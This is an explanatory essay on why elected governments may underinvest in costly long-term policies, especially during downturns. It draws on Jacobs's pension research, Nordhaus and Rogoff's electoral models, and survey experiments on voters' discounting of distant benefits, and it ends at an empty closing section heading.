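# Why democracies may struggle to adopt costly long-term policies in bad economic times

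## What counts as a costly long-term policy, and as bad economic times?

Some public policies require people to give up money or comfort now for benefits that arrive years later. Examples include carbon pricing, raising the pension age, paying down government debt and building flood walls. Many politicians and academics believe that elected governments are bad at adopting such policies, because the sacrifice comes before the next election and the benefit after it, and that a weak economy makes the problem worse. Economists and political scientists have argued about this since the 1970s.

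The flood barrier under construction in Bridgwater, a town in Somerset in south-west England, is an example of a costly long-term policy. Much of the town lies below high tide level. Somerset Council's *Bridgwater Tidal Barrier Scheme* puts the cost at £249 million and forecasts £7.50 of benefit for every £1 spent, with better protection for 11,300 homes and 1,500 businesses. The barrier takes about £59 million of government money in the 2026/27 budget year alone, according to the Environment Agency's *£1.4bn flood investment unleashed to protect homes and businesses* (2026). Somerset Council's *About the Bridgwater Tidal Barrier Scheme* says the protection should last until 2125, long after Britain's next general election, which must be held by 2029.

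Jacobs (2008), in *The Politics of When*, calls this kind of choice a policy investment, meaning a policy that imposes costs now in return for larger benefits later. A government that refuses to build a barrier in the wrong place, where it would never earn back its cost, isn't being short-sighted. Short-termism (some writers say political myopia, or presentism) means choosing a smaller benefit now over a larger one later, so the charge is fair only if the later benefit really is larger, which is always a forecast. The cost is partly a forecast too, since the £249 million is a 2024 baseline, and *Bridgwater Tidal Barrier Scheme*, a government document, describes a design review that aims, among other things, to mitigate cost increases.

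Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. In the standard formula, a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth B/(1 + r)^t today, where r is the yearly discount rate. At a rate of 1 percent, £100 of flood damage avoided fifty years from now is worth about £61 today. At 3 percent it is worth £23, and at 5 percent £9. Two people who agree on every fact about a flood barrier can therefore still disagree about whether to build it. Chartered ABS's *Calculating the trade-off between short and long-term benefits in policy-making* says people discount because they are impatient and because they expect to be richer later, when an extra pound will matter less to them. Doubt can look like discounting. Someone who cares about the year 2100 as much as anybody may still refuse to pay for a barrier because they don't trust the government to finish it.

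In the study of elections, the incumbent is the politician or party now in office, and retrospective voting means judging the incumbent by how things have gone rather than by anyone's promises. A flood channel in Winnipeg shows the trouble this can cause. Manitoba's premier, Duff Roblin, pushed through the 47-kilometre channel in the 1960s at a cost of around $63 million. The Environment & Society Portal's *Duff's Ditch* recounts that opponents named it "Roblin's Folly", and estimates that it has since prevented upwards of $10 billion in damage. The Government of Manitoba's *Red River Floodway* puts the figure at "tens of billions". But voters who judged Roblin on results during construction could see only the cost and an unfinished channel. Formal models of elections start from this gap between when voters see a policy's costs and when they see its benefits.

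### Who pays, and when

The cost of a policy investment can be a tax, like the payroll tax that the US Congress raised in 1977 to shore up public pensions, or a cut in a benefit or service. It can also be a higher price. A carbon price makes petrol and heating more expensive, and the design of the law determines how much of the cost falls on consumers and how much on producers. Finally, the cost can be a benefit forgone, as when a council spends a budget surplus on water pipes instead of a tax cut. Politicians treat these costs differently, even though the sums may be the same. *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* (Ogami, 2024), a review of the research, describes an experiment in which Swedish local politicians tended to support long-term investments less when they required tax rises or spending cuts than when they drew on a surplus.

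A costly long-term policy need not involve public money. *Governing for the Future* (Boston, 2014) extends the idea of policy investment to regulation, including the rules that steer trillions of dollars of private capital into power stations and transport. Its examples of long-term problems range from storing radioactive waste to reintegrating prisoners.

Governments can also run the trade backwards, by letting something decay. Skipping maintenance saves money this year and nobody notices until a storm comes. The Environment Agency's announcement speaks of "14 years of decline in flood asset condition" in England before the present programme. (The fourteen years happen to match the time the other main party led the government, so one should read the phrase with some care. The mechanism is real enough.)

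Who pays for a policy is a separate question from when they pay, though people often confuse the two. Jacobs illustrates the difference with a cut in pensions. If the government uses the savings to cut today's taxes, it moves money from pensioners to taxpayers and creates no future benefit. If it uses the savings to pay down debt, pensioners lose just as much, but the cut is an investment because it lowers interest payments for decades.

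Jacobs then applies this to real reforms and reverses the usual ranking. Most scholars had treated Margaret Thatcher's 1986 pension reform in Britain as radical and the American reforms of 1977 and 1983 as modest, because Britain cut benefits far more deeply. Jacobs counts the American reforms as a large investment because the United States passed what was then its largest single peacetime tax increase, worth more than 0.4 percent of GDP a year in the first four years, to build up surpluses for later. He counts the British reform as a small one because it postponed most of the losses. The cuts to Britain's earnings-related pension would reach full force only in 2010, and the savings to future workers would come almost entirely at the expense of future pensioners, which Jacobs calls delayed redistribution.

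Even a clear case like Bridgwater involves some redistribution, because taxpayers all over the country help pay for a barrier that most of them will never live behind. A voter in Newcastle may object to that redistribution without objecting to spending money now for future benefits.

### Four kinds of bad times

"Bad economic times" is at least as vague as "long-term policy". The phrase is used for four situations, and there are reasons to expect different politics in each.

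The most familiar kind of bad economic times is a downturn, a temporary fall in output or rise in unemployment. A sharper downturn is a recession. Tax revenue falls just as spending on benefits rises. People who lose their jobs are much worse off, and others worry about losing theirs. New costs are hard to bear, though this depends on the policy. A government can sell a flood barrier as work for idle builders, but it can't easily do that with a carbon tax. Policies that move workers between industries have a further problem. Furceri, Ostry and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Treacherous Political Economy of Structural Reform*, find that loosening market rules yields less growth when done during a recession, and they suspect this is because workers then struggle to find new jobs.

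High inflation affects every household, and a carbon price adds to the price rises people are already angry about. Budget cuts, by contrast, have an immediate use when inflation is high. The International Monetary Fund (2023) argued that tighter budgets would let central banks raise interest rates by less, at a time when governments also faced pressure to raise public wages and pensions to catch up with past price rises. *Macroeconomic and distributional effects of fiscal consolidation measures in EU countries* finds that budget tightening in the European Union raises unemployment and income inequality but lowers inflation. Budget tightening therefore helps when the problem is inflation and does harm when the problem is unemployment, so a study that pools the two kinds of bad times will average opposite effects.

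In a debt crisis, the government runs out of fiscal space, meaning room to borrow or spend more without endangering its finances. A banking crisis can cause this if the state has to rescue the banks. *Fiscal Consolidation* (Balasundharam, Basdevant and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 60 percent of low-income countries and 30 percent of emerging economies were in debt distress or at high risk of it. Lenders may set the terms in such a crisis. A government with no money and no credit won't build a barrier, however far-sighted its voters are, and it may make painful cuts that they didn't want.

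Stagnation is growth that stays near zero for many years. Four of the nineteen euro-area countries had a lower GDP per person in 2016 than in 2008, according to *How to Make Sense of the Structural Reform Lists* (auf dem Brinke and Enderlein, 2017). A politician in a downturn can promise to act once the economy recovers, but that promise becomes less credible the longer stagnation lasts.

In a cross-national survey experiment in Ogami's review, people who expected living standards to keep rising were more willing to make sacrifices for future generations. This is surprising if people discount the future partly because they expect to be richer later, since those who expect stagnation should then discount less and be readier to invest. Hope may matter more here than this calculation, though one survey can't settle that.

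Real crises overlap, and researchers often can't distinguish them in the data. Furceri and colleagues sort years by whether economic activity was strong or weak, which can group an ordinary recession with a debt crisis.

### Why budget cuts and market reforms are poor stand-ins

Most of the cross-country evidence on costly policies in bad times concerns fiscal consolidation and structural reform, not policies such as flood barriers or carbon prices. Fiscal consolidation, also called austerity, means raising taxes or cutting spending to reduce a government's deficit. Structural reform means changing the rules of markets such as those for trade, finance, products or labour. Researchers can date both and compare them across many countries, which is a good reason to study them but doesn't make them policy investments.

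Consolidation often fails to reduce debt relative to the size of the economy, which weakens the case for counting it as an investment that hurts now and leaves less debt later. Ando, Asonuma and colleagues (2023) studied 21 advanced and 33 emerging economies and found that the average consolidation has a negligible effect on the ratio of debt to GDP. The reason is partly arithmetic. If a country with a debt of 100 and a yearly output of 100 cuts its deficit by 1, and output falls by 0.5 as a result, the ratio goes from 100 percent to 99/99.5, or about 99.5 percent. If output falls by 1.5, the ratio rises to 99/98.5, or about 100.5 percent, even before counting the lost tax revenue. Losses on this scale are most likely in recessions, when a cut tends to shrink output by more than its own size, according to Social Europe's *Fiscal Consolidation Costs Europe Jobs and Deepens Inequality*. Timing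 and design can improve the odds. Ando and colleagues put the chance that a consolidation lowers the debt ratio at about one half on average, and at more than three quarters under favourable conditions, such as a growing economy.

Whether austerity counts as a long-term investment also depends on what the government cuts. In *Austerity and the path of least resistance*, Jacques examined the budgets of 17 rich countries between 1980 and 2014 and found that during fiscal consolidations, governments tend to protect pensions and health care and cut infrastructure and research. Austerity of that kind is close to the opposite of a policy investment, because it leaves the country worse off both now and later. *The Output Effects of Fiscal Consolidations* (2021), which covers 70 countries, finds that when public investment bears more than its share of the cuts, a consolidation worth 1 percent of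 GDP lowers output by 0.7 percent within three years. A voter who punishes a government for such cuts could be doing so out of concern for the future.

Structural reform is hard to define. Auf dem Brinke and Enderlein define it as all government reforms that improve the functioning of the economy with the aim of higher GDP in the long term, which comes close to making every structural reform good by definition. They acknowledge the difficulty by quoting the economist Kaushik Basu's joke that structural reform is safe advice because no one knows what it means, so the adviser can claim to have been right if growth comes and say the country failed to reform if it doesn't.

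The main dataset covers a narrower range of policies. In *Structural Reforms and Elections*, Alberto Alesina and colleagues coded changes in domestic finance, external finance, trade, product markets and labour markets in 90 economies from 1973 to 2014. Reform here means liberalisation in one of these areas, so the dataset does not cover pensions, schools or carbon prices.

Liberalisations raise output on average, but slowly. Furceri and colleagues, using the same data, find that a major liberalisation is associated with about 1 percent more output after five years, with very little of the gain at the start. A European Central Bank paper reported by Eunews (2026) finds that major labour market reforms generally raise private investment by 5 percent within six years. These delayed gains do make liberalisation look like an investment. But financial liberalisation also tends to raise inequality,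 so some of its opponents may correctly foresee that the long-run gains will go to other people.

### Three claims in one

Boston collects versions of the popular complaint that democracies favor the present over the future. Al Gore wrote that "the future whispers while the present shouts", and Japan's prime minister Yoshihiko Noda told the United Nations in 2012 that parliaments of people living now invite politics that burden silent future generations. When extended to bad economic times, the complaint contains three claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

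The first is that democracies invest too little in the future. Too little by what standard? Boston admits that reasonable people differ over discount rates and over which risks to tackle first, and he suggests a modest test: whether governments fail to prevent harms that are serious, clearly foreseeable and affordable to avoid. A comparison with autocracies would be another test, and a country could pass one and fail the other. (Whether an electorate that declines to pay has failed at something, or has simply decided, is a moral dispute that no dataset will resolve.)

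The second claim is that democracies invest even less in bad times. Testing it requires comparing the same countries in good and bad years, ideally specifying the kind of bad year. The claim could hold for a country that invests plenty on average, but not for one that never invests.

The third is that voters are the reason, but there are strong rival explanations. Organised interest groups lobby against costs that fall on them. Politicians may fear that the next government will undo whatever they build. In a debt crisis, the government may not have the money. Jacobs's pension cases are also hard to explain by elections alone. Thatcher had a huge majority and a divided opposition, which made her about as safe from voters as a democratic leader can be, yet her government invested less than American presidents who could not count on re-election. Jacobs argues that politicians still need some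 protection from punishment at the polls before they will impose costs early, but that what they do with this protection depends heavily on whether the groups closest to them can shift the costs to someone else.

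## Why would elections discourage policies that cost now and pay later?

A politician who wants to stay in office has a reason to avoid any policy that hurts voters before the election and helps them after it, even a policy the politician believes in. A simple rule describes the choice. Let B be the policy's net gain to society, after subtracting its costs and discounting its later benefits. Let w be the weight the incumbent gives to that gain, p the probability of re-election that the incumbent loses by adopting the policy, and R the value of holding office. The incumbent adopts the policy only if

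w × B > p × R

A small electoral risk can stop a very good policy. Suppose B is 100, R is 1,000 and p is 0.05, so that the policy lowers the chance of re-election by five percentage points. The expected political loss is 50, so w must exceed 0.5, which means the incumbent has to value a unit of public benefit more than half as much as a unit of private benefit. If the policy lowers the chance of re-election by only two points, a weight above 0.2 is enough. If it lowers the chance by ten points, the weight must exceed 1, and few politicians value public benefit more than their own.

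The rule doesn't explain why voters would punish a policy that is good for them. If they understood and trusted the policy, p would be negative and the incumbent would gain votes by investing. Most of the theory is about why this doesn't happen.

### Booms before elections

The best-known early answer is retrospective voting, in which voters judge a government by its past performance. William Nordhaus built a formal model on this idea in 1975, and *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle* (Nordhaus, 1989) restates it and compares it with its rivals. In the model, parties care only about votes, and lower unemployment today brings higher inflation both now and later. The government therefore fights inflation early in its term and stimulates the economy as the election approaches.

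*Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus* (Dubois, 2016) reduces the model to two periods, with the election at the end of the second. Output rises above normal only when inflation is higher than people expected, and people expect inflation to match the previous period's. Voters dislike inflation and dislike output below a target level. By election day they have partly forgotten the first period.

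Suppose, using invented numbers, that the output target is one point above normal, all the other weights in the model are 1, and voters count the first period two-thirds as heavily as the second. A vote-maximising government then cuts inflation by a quarter of a point in the first period, which pushes output a quarter of a point below normal. In the second period it raises inflation by half a point, and output runs half a point above normal. Inflation ends the cycle a quarter of a point higher than it started.

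Retrospective voting would discourage these policies even if voters forgot nothing. If voters remembered the first period perfectly, the government would skip the early slump, but it would still create the boom, because the boom's extra inflation carries over into the years after the vote. A policy investment reverses the boom's timing, with the pain first and the reward after the election, so the same voters would punish it. Nordhaus concluded in 1975, in a line Jacobs quotes, that a democracy that judges parties retrospectively "will make decisions biased against future generations".

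Voters do seem to forget. *What's the Half-Life of the Economic Vote?* finds that the effect of economic growth on votes halves after about a year and a half and approaches zero after five years. (Growth over the whole five years still affects how people vote, so the forgetting is far from complete.)

The cycle itself has been harder to find. Dubois lists seven early statistical studies that support Nordhaus's theory and seven that don't. Critics also objected that the government would have to fool the same people in the same way every few years. If voters foresee the policy, inflation no longer surprises anyone, the government gains nothing from it, and the cycle disappears. By 1989 Nordhaus partly agreed, writing that regularities in the political cycle would probably erode as voters learned about the manipulation.

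### When voters cannot see the investment

*Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles* (Rogoff, 1987 working paper; journal article 1990) presents a model in which elections create a bias against investment even though voters aren't gullible. Everyone in the model wants low taxes, good public services now, and public investment for later. More competent leaders provide more public goods from the same taxes. Voters see their taxes and current services immediately, but they see investment only in the next period, after the election. They can't find out who is competent just by asking, because the incumbent and the challenger both have a motive to lie.

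Suppose taxes bring in 10 units, which an incompetent leader turns into 10 units of public goods and a competent one into 14, and that the ideal is to spend half on services and half on investment. The competent leader would then provide 7 units of each, and the incompetent leader 5. But the incompetent leader could also provide 7 units of services by investing only 3, and voters wouldn't find out until after the election. To look different, the competent leader provides, say, 8 units of services, which leaves 6 for investment. An incompetent leader who copied this would have only 2 left to invest. Leaders in the model live in the country too, so they share the harm from low investment. If investing only 2 does more harm than even an ambitious incompetent leader will accept, voters can conclude that anyone who provides 8 units of services is competent.

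The competent leader invests too little, while the incompetent one, whom voters would identify anyway, invests the ideal amount. In Rogoff's full version, the competent leader also cuts taxes too far. The distortion grows with the value of office, because incompetent leaders become more willing to copy competent ones, who then have to go further to stand out. In a related model, leaders are less tempted to distort policy during economic turbulence, because voters can then infer less about ability from results.

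Voters tend to re-elect the competent leader even though they know about the missing investment, because the money is already gone by election day and they care about who will govern better next. Rogoff argues that this pre-election signaling may be worthwhile overall because it helps voters judge competence. A law that fixed the election-year budget in advance would prevent the distortion, but voters would lose that information and the government couldn't respond to events. A weaker law could be worse than none, since competent leaders would find a more wasteful way to prove themselves.

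This defence works only if voters can judge leaders' competence correctly from taxes and services, which is difficult. It also requires voters to see an investment's results before the next election. In Rogoff's model, leaders invest the right amount between elections because voters will see the results in time to judge them. A pension fund or a flood barrier may take decades to show its benefits. With a delay that long, leaders would presumably be tempted to underinvest in every year of the term.

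Delayed benefits alone may not cause short-termism. Aidt and Dutta (2007) argue in *Policy myopia and economic growth* that rational voters accept a bias towards short-term projects only when the delay combines with economic growth and binding limits on government revenue. They call this "second best" myopia, meaning that voters get the best outcome they can with their limited control over politicians, but not their ideal one. In *Policy Myopia*, Aidt, Dutta and Loukoianova describe voters as setting a performance standard that a politician must meet to win re-election.

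Sensible voters might set a standard that lets politicians neglect the future, because a standard works only if politicians find it worth meeting. If voters demand too much, the incumbent may give up on re-election and get what he can from the current term. So voters ask for less than they want, and they accept some neglect of long-term projects because those are the hardest to check.

Aidt and Dutta argue that growth in government eventually leads to this kind of myopia. Their theory therefore gives mixed support to the idea that bad times make democracies more myopic. A slump tightens the limits on revenue, which should increase myopia, but it also interrupts the growth that myopia depends on.

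### Governments that expect to lose

A government may also neglect the future because it expects someone else to be in power by then. *A positive theory of fiscal deficits and government debt* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1990) studies parties that alternate in office and disagree about how to divide spending between two public goods.

Suppose one party cares only about defence, the other cares only about health, and each has an even chance of winning the next election. The defence party is in office and borrows 10 to buy more defence. Whoever wins the election must repay the 10 (ignoring interest). If the defence party wins, it has 10 less to spend on defence. If the health party wins, it has 10 less to spend on health, which doesn't matter to the defence party. The defence party therefore gets 10 now for an expected cost of 5. If its chance of re-election were only 20 percent, the expected cost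 would be 2. Both parties reason this way when in office, so the country ends up with more debt than it would if they agreed on what to buy.

The government could refuse to pay down debt even if it knew that doing so would lose it no votes, because the savings would go to a rival who would spend them on what the government considers the wrong things. In the decision rule, w × B is small even when p is zero.

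Azzimonti (2013), in *The dynamics of public investment under persistent electoral advantage*, finds a similar result for infrastructure. When groups disagree about spending targeted at particular constituencies, governments become short-sighted and spend too much on their own supporters and too little on infrastructure.

The argument is strongest for policies that leave the next government with money to spend as it likes, such as debt reduction. It is weaker for a flood barrier, which protects the same houses whoever is in power, although a rival may still be the one who opens it.

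### Organised losers and doubtful promises

The people who pay for a policy are often better organised than those who benefit. Suppose a policy brings £100 million of benefits to ten million people and costs fifty firms £50 million. Each person gains £10 and each firm loses £1 million. The firms will hire lobbyists, but few people will write to their representative about £10, so the policy can fail even if everyone is perfectly far-sighted.

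Jacobs thinks organised groups look further ahead than the average voter and will in principle accept a cost now to avoid a larger one later. But they prefer to push the problem onto somebody else. An employers' association that foresees rising pension contributions would rather the government cut future pensions than pay more today. Jacobs claims that investment is most likely when the groups can't shift the costs and have to bear them themselves.

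The United States invested more in its pensions than Britain did, although many scholars expect painful reform to be harder where more people can block it. Power over American pensions was spread between the president, two houses of Congress and a decentralised system within each house, while Thatcher's government faced far fewer obstacles. The American reform of 1983 brought quick tax increases and benefit cuts worth more than half a percent of GDP, so workers and pensioners both paid. Two countries can't establish a general law, but they show that the ability to block a policy can also stop groups from shifting its costs onto each other.

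Costly policies also risk being repealed because, as Boston puts it, even the most far-sighted leaders cannot bind their successors. A later government can abolish a policy after the public has paid for it but before the benefits arrive.

This doubt greatly raises the weight w that the decision rule requires. Suppose the net gain of 100 is 150 in benefits minus 50 in costs. If there is a 30 percent chance that a later government will repeal the policy before the benefits arrive, the expected benefits fall to 105 and the expected net gain to 55. The weight w must then exceed 0.91 instead of 0.5. At a 40 percent chance of repeal, the expected net gain is only 40, and w must exceed 1.25. The expected net gain falls quickly because the costs are incurred even if the policy is repealed. Voters can also take the chance of repeal into account, so p may rise as well.

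### Jacobs's conditions for investment

*Governing for the Long Term* (Jacobs, 2011) combines several of these ideas. The book, which is about pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, describes three conditions that make policy investment more likely.

- **Electoral safety.** Politicians need some protection from losing office over the policy. Jacobs traces the electoral risk to voters' scarce attention. Everyone notices a tax rise, but few people notice a pension shortfall thirty years away.
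- **Expected returns.** Political elites have to agree that the policy will deliver long-term benefits and that the risk of failure is low. The effects of long-term policies are complex, which makes this hard. It helps if the design makes it difficult for later politicians to raid the proceeds.
- **Institutional capacity.** The organised groups that would bear the cost have to find investment attractive enough compared with their other options, such as shifting the cost to someone else.

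*Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking* applies similar ideas to climate policy in rich democracies. It argues that proportional representation gives politicians more electoral safety. A party that loses a few percent of the vote under that system loses a few percent of the seats, whereas under the British system it can lose power. Close cooperation between industry and the state also helps, because the government can then compensate the losers and weaken organised opposition. The paper finds that the two institutions reinforce each other. Many of the countries with both are in northern Europe, though, and have much else in common.

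Electoral safety is the most doubtful of the three conditions. Thatcher was very safe electorally but invested little. In Azzimonti's model, underinvestment is worse when one party has a lasting electoral advantage than when the parties are evenly matched. In Swedish local government, stronger electoral competition seems to be associated with more investment.

### What Portuguese mayors built before elections

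In Portugal, public investment rises as an election approaches, though it should fall if elections discourage investment. *Election Results and Opportunistic Policies* (Aidt, Veiga and Veiga, 2009; journal version 2011) covers 278 Portuguese municipalities between 1979 and 2005. Portugal is a good place to test the effect of elections because every municipality votes on the same day under the same rules, and mayors can't choose the date. Mayors have little control over their revenue, about 70 percent of which comes from the central government and the European Union, or over current spending, much of which goes on salaries, but they do control when to build things.

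The study compares each municipality's investment spending in an election year with its average over the term. It relates this difference to the winning margin, which is the gap in vote share between the mayor's party and its largest opponent. Spending can affect the margin, but a mayor who expects a close race may also spend more, so the study estimates both effects together.

A mayor who doubles investment in the election year, relative to the average for the term, gains about 6 to 8 percentage points in winning margin, enough to decide a close election. Mayors who are safer electorally increase investment less before elections. Each additional percentage point of winning margin reduces the election-year increase by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points.

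To separate the two effects, Aidt and colleagues have to assume that some things, such as central government grants and the share of residents over 65, affect a mayor's spending without directly affecting the vote. The assumption about age is debatable, since older people may vote differently. Dubois also cites a study in which Adi Brender and Allan Drazen find that running a deficit before an election doesn't improve the chance of re-election, though a mayor can bring building work forward without running a deficit.

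The study supports the reasoning behind Rogoff's model, even though the finding looks like the opposite of his prediction. Rogoff assumed that voters see current services and can't see investment. In a Portuguese town the reverse is closer to the truth, because residents notice a new road more than the salaries of town hall clerks. Veiga and Veiga (2004) found that Portuguese municipalities raised spending before elections, especially on visible items such as highways and streets. Aidt and colleagues therefore replace "consumption" and "investment" in their version of the model with spending that voters can observe at once and spending that they can't.

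The decision rule leads to the same conclusion. If building a road *wins* votes, p is negative, and the mayor will build it even if it doesn't benefit the town. A mayor under electoral pressure may therefore resurface the main street and leave the water pipes alone, although work on either would count as investment. Many projects that suit an election year also start to benefit people almost immediately, so they are poor examples of policies with immediate costs and delayed benefits.

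The Portuguese study measures when mayors spend within a term, so it can't show whether they invest too little overall. The timing may also differ between towns and countries. *Now or Later?* (Gupta, Liu and Mulas-Granados, 2015) studied 80 democracies from 1975 to 2012 and found that public investment grows faster early in the electoral cycle. This fits Rogoff's model, in which leaders favour other spending as the vote approaches. It also fits a simpler explanation, which is that national projects take years to build, so a government that wants to open a railway before the next election has to start early.

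## Are voters short-sighted, and do politicians think they are?

Theories of electoral short-termism usually assume that voters give little weight to distant benefits, or that politicians believe they do. Until about 2008, hardly anyone had tested either assumption directly. Since then, researchers have relied mostly on survey experiments, in which they show randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of the same proposal, so any difference in the groups' answers is probably due to the wording. These experiments show that voters do prefer earlier benefits, but only moderately, and perhaps largely because they doubt that governments will deliver. Politicians disagree about how patient voters are. Swedish councillors seem less concerned about when the next election is than about where the money will come from.

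### Impatience and doubt

Impatient voters are hard to tell apart from voters who doubt that a benefit will arrive. Suppose one voter discounts the future at 2 percent a year. Another doesn't discount at all, but thinks there is a 2 percent chance each year that a government will cancel the policy or spend the money on something else. The first voter values $100 arriving in five years at about $91 today, and $100 arriving in forty years at about $45. The second values them at about $90 and $45. The two would vote the same way on nearly every proposal, but a credible promise to keep the policy in place would win over only the second.

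Jacobs and the political scientist Scott Matthews tried to separate the two in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012). They surveyed Americans online in two waves in 2008 about Social Security, the public pension programme, which workers fund through a payroll tax. Respondents read a short brief saying that the programme would eventually run into financial trouble. A reform would immediately raise the average worker's payroll tax and cut the typical pensioner's benefit, each by $300 a year. This would avoid much larger tax rises and benefit cuts in the future. The researchers randomly varied whether those larger changes were 5, 10 or 40 years away.

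*Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008) reports the first wave, with 1,067 respondents, in detail. Most respondents opposed the reform. On a scale from 0 (strongest opposition) to 1 (strongest support), average support was about 0.45 when the trouble was 5 years away, 0.40 at 10 years and 0.35 at 40 years. The fall of 0.10 is modest, about the same as the difference that a college degree makes. *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013), a later summary of the whole study, puts support nearly 20 percent higher at 5 years than at 40.

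Some of this could be good arithmetic. Paying $300 a year for 5 years to avoid losing $600 a year is a much better deal than paying for 40 years to avoid the same loss. The yearly return falls from about 15 percent to about 2 percent. Jacobs and Matthews therefore gave some people versions in which the later loss grew with the wait, from $350 at 5 years to $950 at 40, which is roughly what $300 becomes at 2.9 percent interest. They could detect no change in the effect of delay. People apparently noticed the wait and ignored the rate of return. (The margin of error was wide, so a moderate change could have escaped them.)

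The study's design largely rules out inattention to distant benefits as another reason for favouring the present. The brief repeated the benefits several times, and a summary stayed on the screen while people answered. The delay still reduced support.

The effect of the delay depended on trust in government. The survey included a standard question on whether people in government waste a lot of tax money, some of it or not very much. Among respondents who answered "a lot", moving the benefit from 40 years away to 5 raised willingness to pay by about 18 points on a 100-point scale. Among everyone else, the delay had no detectable effect.

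The 18-point figure calls for some caution because it comes from a group of 193 people and depends on one of three questions about support and one of three about trust. The other two trust questions, on whether officials are crooked and whether government serves a few big interests, made no difference. Jacobs and Matthews have a good reason to prefer the question about waste, because a plan to build up savings for decades depends on officials not wasting them. But researchers who test enough combinations of questions will usually find an effect in one of them, even if only by chance.

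The second wave makes the finding more believable. With more respondents, Jacobs and Matthews again concluded that doubt was the main reason for discounting, and they had a second piece of evidence. Some respondents had read that experts expected the reform to be easy to carry out, with one calling it "a simple matter of bookkeeping". In the first wave, this reassurance barely changed people's estimate of the reform's chances and didn't detectably alter the effect of delay. In the full study, it significantly reduced that effect.

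They found little evidence that people were simply impatient or wanted to postpone the cost because they expected to be better off later. The second finding is relevant to hard times, because a household short of money now has an obvious reason to prefer paying later.

### Who controls the money

If doubt is the obstacle, support should rise when people trust whoever will handle the money. Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, tested this with three more experiments on representative samples of American adults. In the first, they asked everyone about raising the petrol tax by a few cents a gallon to repair roads and bridges, but varied who would run the repairs. Americans trust local governments and the Army Corps of Engineers more than they trust Congress, and support was one-third higher with either of them in charge than with Congress, according to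 the researchers' summary, *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods*.

Support among conservatives doubled when local governments were in charge instead of Congress. American conservatives often prefer local government to Washington on principle, so some of that increase may not come from doubt that Congress would keep its promises. But Jacobs and Matthews attribute the overall difference in support to how confident people were that each body would keep its promises.

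The other two experiments tested budget rules. People were more willing to pay when the revenue would go into a trust fund, a separate account for one stated purpose. This was true for goods as different as environmental protection and border control. Giving budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials had little effect. Such officials might protect long-term spending and invest more wisely than politicians, but putting them in charge doesn't seem to make voters much more willing to pay.

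These three experiments show that doubt lowers support for public investment. None of them varied how long people would have to wait, so the claim that doubt grows with delay still rests on the pension study. Whether distrust is a good reason to oppose such investment is a moral question.

### Delay compared with cost and size

A Finnish experiment from February 2019 suggests that most people are willing to wait ten years for a policy to pay off. Each of 830 adults chose seven times between two invented policies. The policies varied randomly in seven respects, including the subject, the tax cost, the size and likelihood of the benefit, and when the benefit would arrive. People were about as likely to choose policies that paid off in 5 to 10 years as policies that paid off within 2 years. A wait of 20 to 30 years made them 3.7 percentage points less likely to choose a policy. A significant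 tax increase reduced that likelihood by about 19 points, and disagreement between politicians and experts reduced it by about 6 points.

Finns who distrusted politicians and parliament were not detectably more put off by delay than other Finns. This counts against the American finding but doesn't refute it. The Finnish descriptions stated how likely each policy was to work, so respondents had less reason to rely on trust when judging the policies. Only 87 respondents had high trust, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

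One Finnish result is close to a test of policy investment. A small tax increase did not reduce support for a policy when the benefits came soon, but reduced it by about seven points when they were 20 to 30 years away. This may be a fluke, since the design allows 28 such comparisons, and one or two would pass the usual statistical test by chance.

If voters were simply selfish, their support should drop sharply for benefits that arrive after they die. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, looked for this drop among 2,405 people in the United Kingdom. Each person chose eight times between two policies for saving lives, which differed in cost, subject, number of lives saved and when the benefits would arrive.

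Support among people over 55 declined steadily as the wait grew, with no sharp drop. They were 10 points less likely to choose a policy that paid off in 30 years than one that paid off in 10, 9 points less likely to choose a 50-year wait than a 30-year wait, and 8 points less likely to choose a 100-year wait than a 65-year wait. Doubt that the policy will pay off fits this pattern better than selfishness does, because the chance that something goes wrong keeps growing after the voter is dead. A general preference for sooner over later would fit equally well, and Barnfield's design can't separate it from doubt.

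The number of lives saved affected people's choices more than when they would be saved. People much preferred a policy that would save 100,000 lives in the far future to one that would save 500 within their own lifetimes. This rules out only extreme short-sightedness, because the first policy saves 200 times as many people. Respondents also saw only the policy's total cost, between £10 million and £500 million, and not how much tax they would pay for it themselves. Support might have fallen faster with delay if they had seen their own share, since in the pension study delay had the strongest effect when people had to say whether they themselves would pay.

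Impatience probably plays some part. In a survey by Ardanaz, Keefer and colleagues, patient people cared more than others about the future costs of procyclical budgets, which raise spending in good years and cut it in bad ones. People's time horizons can also change. In *Valuing the Future*, Gazmararian (2024) compared new parents with otherwise similar people and found that becoming a parent raised support for addressing climate change by 4.3 percentage points. Longer time horizons seem to explain part of the increase. Barnfield found the same pattern of discounting among parents and non-parents, but compared different people, whereas Gazmararian tracked the same people over time.

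### Votes for relief and for preparedness

Survey respondents lose nothing by giving a generous answer, so it helps to look at real votes as well. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American election returns with federal spending on disaster relief and on preparation for future disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparedness. In *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent* (2012), Malhotra reports that doubling relief payments before an election raised the incumbent's share of the vote by about 0.5 percentage points on average in data from 1988 to 2004.

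Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, twice the return that Somerset Council forecasts for its flood barrier. A president who cared only about votes would still spend the money on relief, even if no voter opposed preparedness.

The study provides much stronger evidence that voters fail to reward prevention than it does about why. They may be impatient, but they may also never have heard of the spending. A family knows when it has received a relief cheque, but it can't tell when prevention has saved its house from a flood. Jacobs and Matthews told people about the future benefit before asking for their opinion, which elections don't do. A footnote in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* adds that Healy and Malhotra found no effect of timing itself, possibly because the timings they compared were only two years apart.

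The experiments and the election returns are therefore compatible. Voters can be fairly patient about a policy somebody has explained to them and still give an incumbent no credit for one they haven't noticed. Inattention may be a more serious problem for incumbents than impatience, since most voters will never read a policy brief.

### What Canadian politicians believe about voters

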